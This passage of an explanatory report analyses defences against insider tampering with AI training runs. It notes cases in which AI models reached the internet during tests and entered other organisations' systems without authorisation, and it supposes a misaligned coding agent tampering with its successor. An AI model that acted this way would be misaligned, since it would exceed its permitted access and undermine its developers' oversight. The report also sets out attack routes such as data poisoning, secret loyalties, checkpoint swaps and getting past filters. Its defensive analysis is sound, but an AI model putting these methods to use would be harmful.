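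A second approver adds more protection when their review is independent of the first. Suppose a reviewer misses a well-hidden malicious change half the time. Two reviewers who each read it carefully would both miss it a quarter of the time, but if the second trusts the first and only skims it, both would still miss it close to half the time. The attacker in the LiteLLM case didn't need to fool a reviewer, because he controlled two engineers' accounts and approved his own release. Requiring each approval to come from a separate physical device would have made that harder.

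Logs help only if the people whose actions they record can't edit them. An administrator who can change a file can usually also change the log of that change, so the machine has to send each log entry somewhere he can't alter it as soon as the entry is written. Banerjee and Aarne suggest write-once drives, which don't allow anyone to overwrite old entries. The hash chains described earlier achieve much the same in software if another team holds copies. An administrator could still turn logging off before he acts, so the other team has to treat any machine that stops sending logs as suspicious. In a run that crashes every three hours, it would have to investigate many gaps caused by ordinary crashes.

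Separating duties means that the people who train a model don't audit it or choose its auditors. The auditors should be able to read the training data but not change it, because reading it helps them understand what they find in the model. Banerjee and Aarne would also divide the filtering work among several teams so that few people know the whole system. They acknowledge that this could produce worse filters and would concentrate power in the few people who do.

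Another proposal is to plant known malicious examples to test whether the filters still work. If an insider had weakened a filter so that it missed 10% of such examples, a test with 50 of them would expose the problem 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). But the test would not detect an insider who exempted only his own files, because the filter would still catch every planted example. Someone therefore also has to compare the filter's code with the approved version.

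### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record private conversations at the company's offices. He is presumed innocent, and nobody has accused him of tampering with a training run.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises a Justice Department press release on the allegations against an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Around 30 September, staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Security cameras had shown the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. On 5 October, prosecutors say, he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another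 room and found a similar recorder with his wallet and identity card.

The engineer worked on a product team, and prosecutors believe he wanted to capture confidential discussions of OpenAI's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. OpenAI has dismissed him, ABC News reported in *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). He was free on bond by 25 November, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

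If the allegations are true, his building pass gave him much more access than his job required. Prosecutors say that before 28 September he used a productivity tool to inquire repeatedly about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. Each inquiry might look harmless, because most companies let staff look up a meeting room. The equivalent for a training run would be an engineer who looks up which data filters the company uses, who approves changes to them and when the approvers are on holiday.

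*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers responded to the case by calling for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls would help against both spies and saboteurs. But OpenAI's staff found this device because it was a physical object in a room where it didn't belong, and a few hundred extra examples in a dataset of 100,000 would be much harder to notice.

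The law may also be less clear about tampering than about bugging. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court ruling on whether it covers an employee who subverts a model using access he was entitled to.

### Executives who can override the controls

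Most of the controls above depend on management wanting them to work. Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security rules, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. A chief executive who gave a very capable model a secret loyalty could use it to sway politicians or public debate. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what concentrated power can lead to.

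Ordinary company decision-making leaves room for this. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. It is reasonable for leaders to make the final decision, but the board committee is then the only body above an executive in this arrangement, and it can act only on the information it receives.

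An executive can't defeat a control as easily if its results go to people he can't dismiss. The company could send copies of its signed logs and checkpoint hashes to an outside auditor as it creates them. An executive could still order a change to the training code, but he couldn't remove the auditor's record of it. The auditor would also need permission to ask the engineers what the change was for.

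Another protection is that executives have usually needed help. To plant a secret loyalty, an executive would have to recruit people who could write the data, get it past the filters and deploy the trained model, and any of them might refuse or go to the authorities. AI agents could weaken this protection, because an executive who controlled obedient agents might need few or no human accomplices.

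### AI agents that write the code

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading developers. Banerjee and Aarne note that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported in December 2025 that AI had written all of his contributions that month. A misaligned agent might use its access to tamper with its successor so that the new model shares its goals. In early 2026, Banerjee and Aarne doubted that the models of that time could do this, but expected that later ones might.

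There is already some evidence that agents exceed the access their developers intended. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet during tests and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The article also mentions incidents at Meta and OpenAI. None of these was an attempt to tamper with training.

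Agents strain two-person approval because they produce so much code. If agents submitted 1,000 changes a day and a person took 15 minutes to check each one, the checking would take 250 hours, or a full working day for about 31 people. Another agent could do the checking, but if it runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, a backdoor or secret loyalty in that model will affect both. A model from a different company would be a better reviewer, and a developer could reserve human review for the few files that matter most, such as the loss function, the data filters and the code that signs checkpoints.

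Training data written by a model need similar care. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each training example. They worry most about models training on their own outputs, because earlier research had found that hidden traits passed only between models built from the same original. But in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, traits passed between different companies' models, so data from another company's model deserve suspicion too.

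In some ways, agents are easier to supervise than people. A developer can record every command an agent issues, keep it in a closed environment with narrow permissions, and test it thousands of times on fake opportunities for sabotage. The developer can also hide the monitoring software and audit plans from the agent. Employees would object to most of these measures. But the measures don't help much if the agent's account has the master key to everything else, as an internal system for coding agents at LiteLLM effectively did.

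### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
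2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by then. The audits themselves have no deadline.

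The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, and it creates no new legal requirements.

The accord does not name tampering by insiders as a risk. Its wording on controls mainly concerns what a model might do. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could reasonably argue that monitoring a model's alignment during training includes checking that nobody has given it a secret loyalty, but a company could just as easily read the text more narrowly.

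The structure is more promising than the list of risks. The second layer separates the people who run the controls from those who check them, and the fourth gives auditors a way to report problems above the executive level. How well this works will depend on unsettled details, such as whether the auditor can inspect training code and logs or only interview staff and read documents. The company also chooses and pays its auditor.

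### Six attacks and the defences against them

The table lists six attacks and the most suitable defence for each. The costs come from the experiments and estimates in earlier sections, and few were measured on a frontier cluster.

| Attack | What would catch it | Cost | Known use by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised machine sends false results | Repeating random steps on other machines | About 1% more computation to repeat 1% of steps | Meta and ByteDance compare machines to find faulty chips |
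| An engineer edits the training code | Independent review, a second build and attested hardware | Reviewers' time; 11–24% longer training in tests on one server | OpenAI requires several approvals for infrastructure code |
| An outsider publishes poisoned web pages | Filters, and later audits of the model | Possibly under 2% more computation, plus many false alarms | Developers filter web data, but have not shown that they can find 250 documents |
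| An insider poisons post-training data | Two-person approval of data, records of who or what wrote each example, and audits that look inside the model | Reviewers' time | Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting access to data for safety classifiers |
| An insider swaps a checkpoint | Comparing the loaded weights with a signed hash | About 24 minutes on one processor core for a model of Llama's size | Nvidia signs models that it publishes, which protects downloads |
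| An executive orders a hidden change | Records that an outside auditor holds, and an independent board committee | Slower decisions and some loss of secrecy | Six companies have promised auditors and board committees |

The swapped checkpoint is the easiest of these attacks to prevent, since the tools exist and take only minutes to run. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude damage to the weights, such as added random noise, because the loss would jump and the developer could compare against earlier checkpoints. A backdoored copy of the model would cause no such jump. Forethought suspects that frontier developers can't yet rule out a swap, which would be surprising given how quick the tools are to run.

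A single compromised machine is manageable if the attacker has to alter many training steps. Randomly checking 1% of steps would catch an attacker who altered 100 of them about 63% of the time, but an attacker who altered only one would escape 99% of the time. It is unclear whether altering one step is enough to plant anything useful to the attacker.

Outsiders can get poisoned data past even a good filter by publishing enough of it. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to publish about 250,000. For a very large model, that would still be only 0.0003% of the training data. Their calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same chance of getting through. An attacker who had studied the filter might need to publish little more than 250, so an insider who leaks the filter could do as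 much harm as one who plants the poison. If a company trains on its users' ratings, outsiders may also be able to poison post-training data by prompting a model to give bad answers and then rating them highly.

The two attacks that seem most likely to succeed today are an insider poisoning post-training data and an executive ordering the tampering. Draganov and colleagues showed that filters can miss poisoned data even when the defender knows what to look for, so the developer's best defense against poisoning is probably to limit who can add data and record where each example came from.

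An executive who orders tampering may have the authority to change every technical control in the table. Auditors and board committees could make such an order riskier for him, but the companies have only just begun to set up this oversight.

### Why the gap persists

Some of the defences are expensive. Asad and Grunseid measured a 13% slowdown from attested hardware on one server. If a whole cluster slowed by as much, a $100 million run would cost about $13 million more, and a 60-day run would take about eight days longer. Repeating every step would cost another $100 million. But signed checkpoints and write-once logs cost very little by comparison, so computing costs can't be the whole explanation.

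Lost staff time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Banerjee and Aarne write that many of their proposals would slow engineers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. A researcher who starts dozens of experiments a day won't want to wait for a colleague to approve each change of dataset. One compromise would be to exempt small experiments and apply the strict rules only to runs that might produce a released model, but this could leave research projects exposed, and Tian is alleged to have tampered with one.

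Secrecy makes it hard to judge how large the gap is. A company has good reason not to publish its filters or its exact rules for approving a release, since attackers would read them. But outsiders then can't tell whether the company has strong controls or none. An external auditor could examine the details in private and publish only a verdict, and this may be the most useful part of the accord.

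Developers have also tended to assume that an attacker is an outsider who wants to break in and steal something. RAND's scale and most of the 2025 frameworks reflect this. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that the same assumption leads companies to check post-training data less carefully than web data, since they expect strangers to poison the web but trust the people who prepare examples in-house. In one respect insiders are the greater threat, because they can find out what the filters detect, which strangers usually can't.

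Finally, developers face little commercial pressure to fix these problems. A model with a hidden backdoor works normally for nearly everyone, and most of the harm may fall on people other than the developer. By contrast, customers notice at once when a service goes down, and a stolen model may soon help a competitor. Banerjee and Aarne expect criminals to have little interest in tampering with models, because ransomware and theft pay better. Developers therefore don't face the steady stream of minor attacks that led banks to take fraud seriously.

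Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will get the necessary research and engineering funded. They want the US government to fund some of it, to write voluntary security standards, and to have its intelligence agencies test developers' defences by attacking them. They also propose hiring private security companies to try to poison frontier models. Some of the testers could pose as insiders, with ordinary staff accounts and a few months to plant a backdoor. Such an exercise would show which of the six attacks still work at a particular company, which no one can learn from the published frameworks alone.
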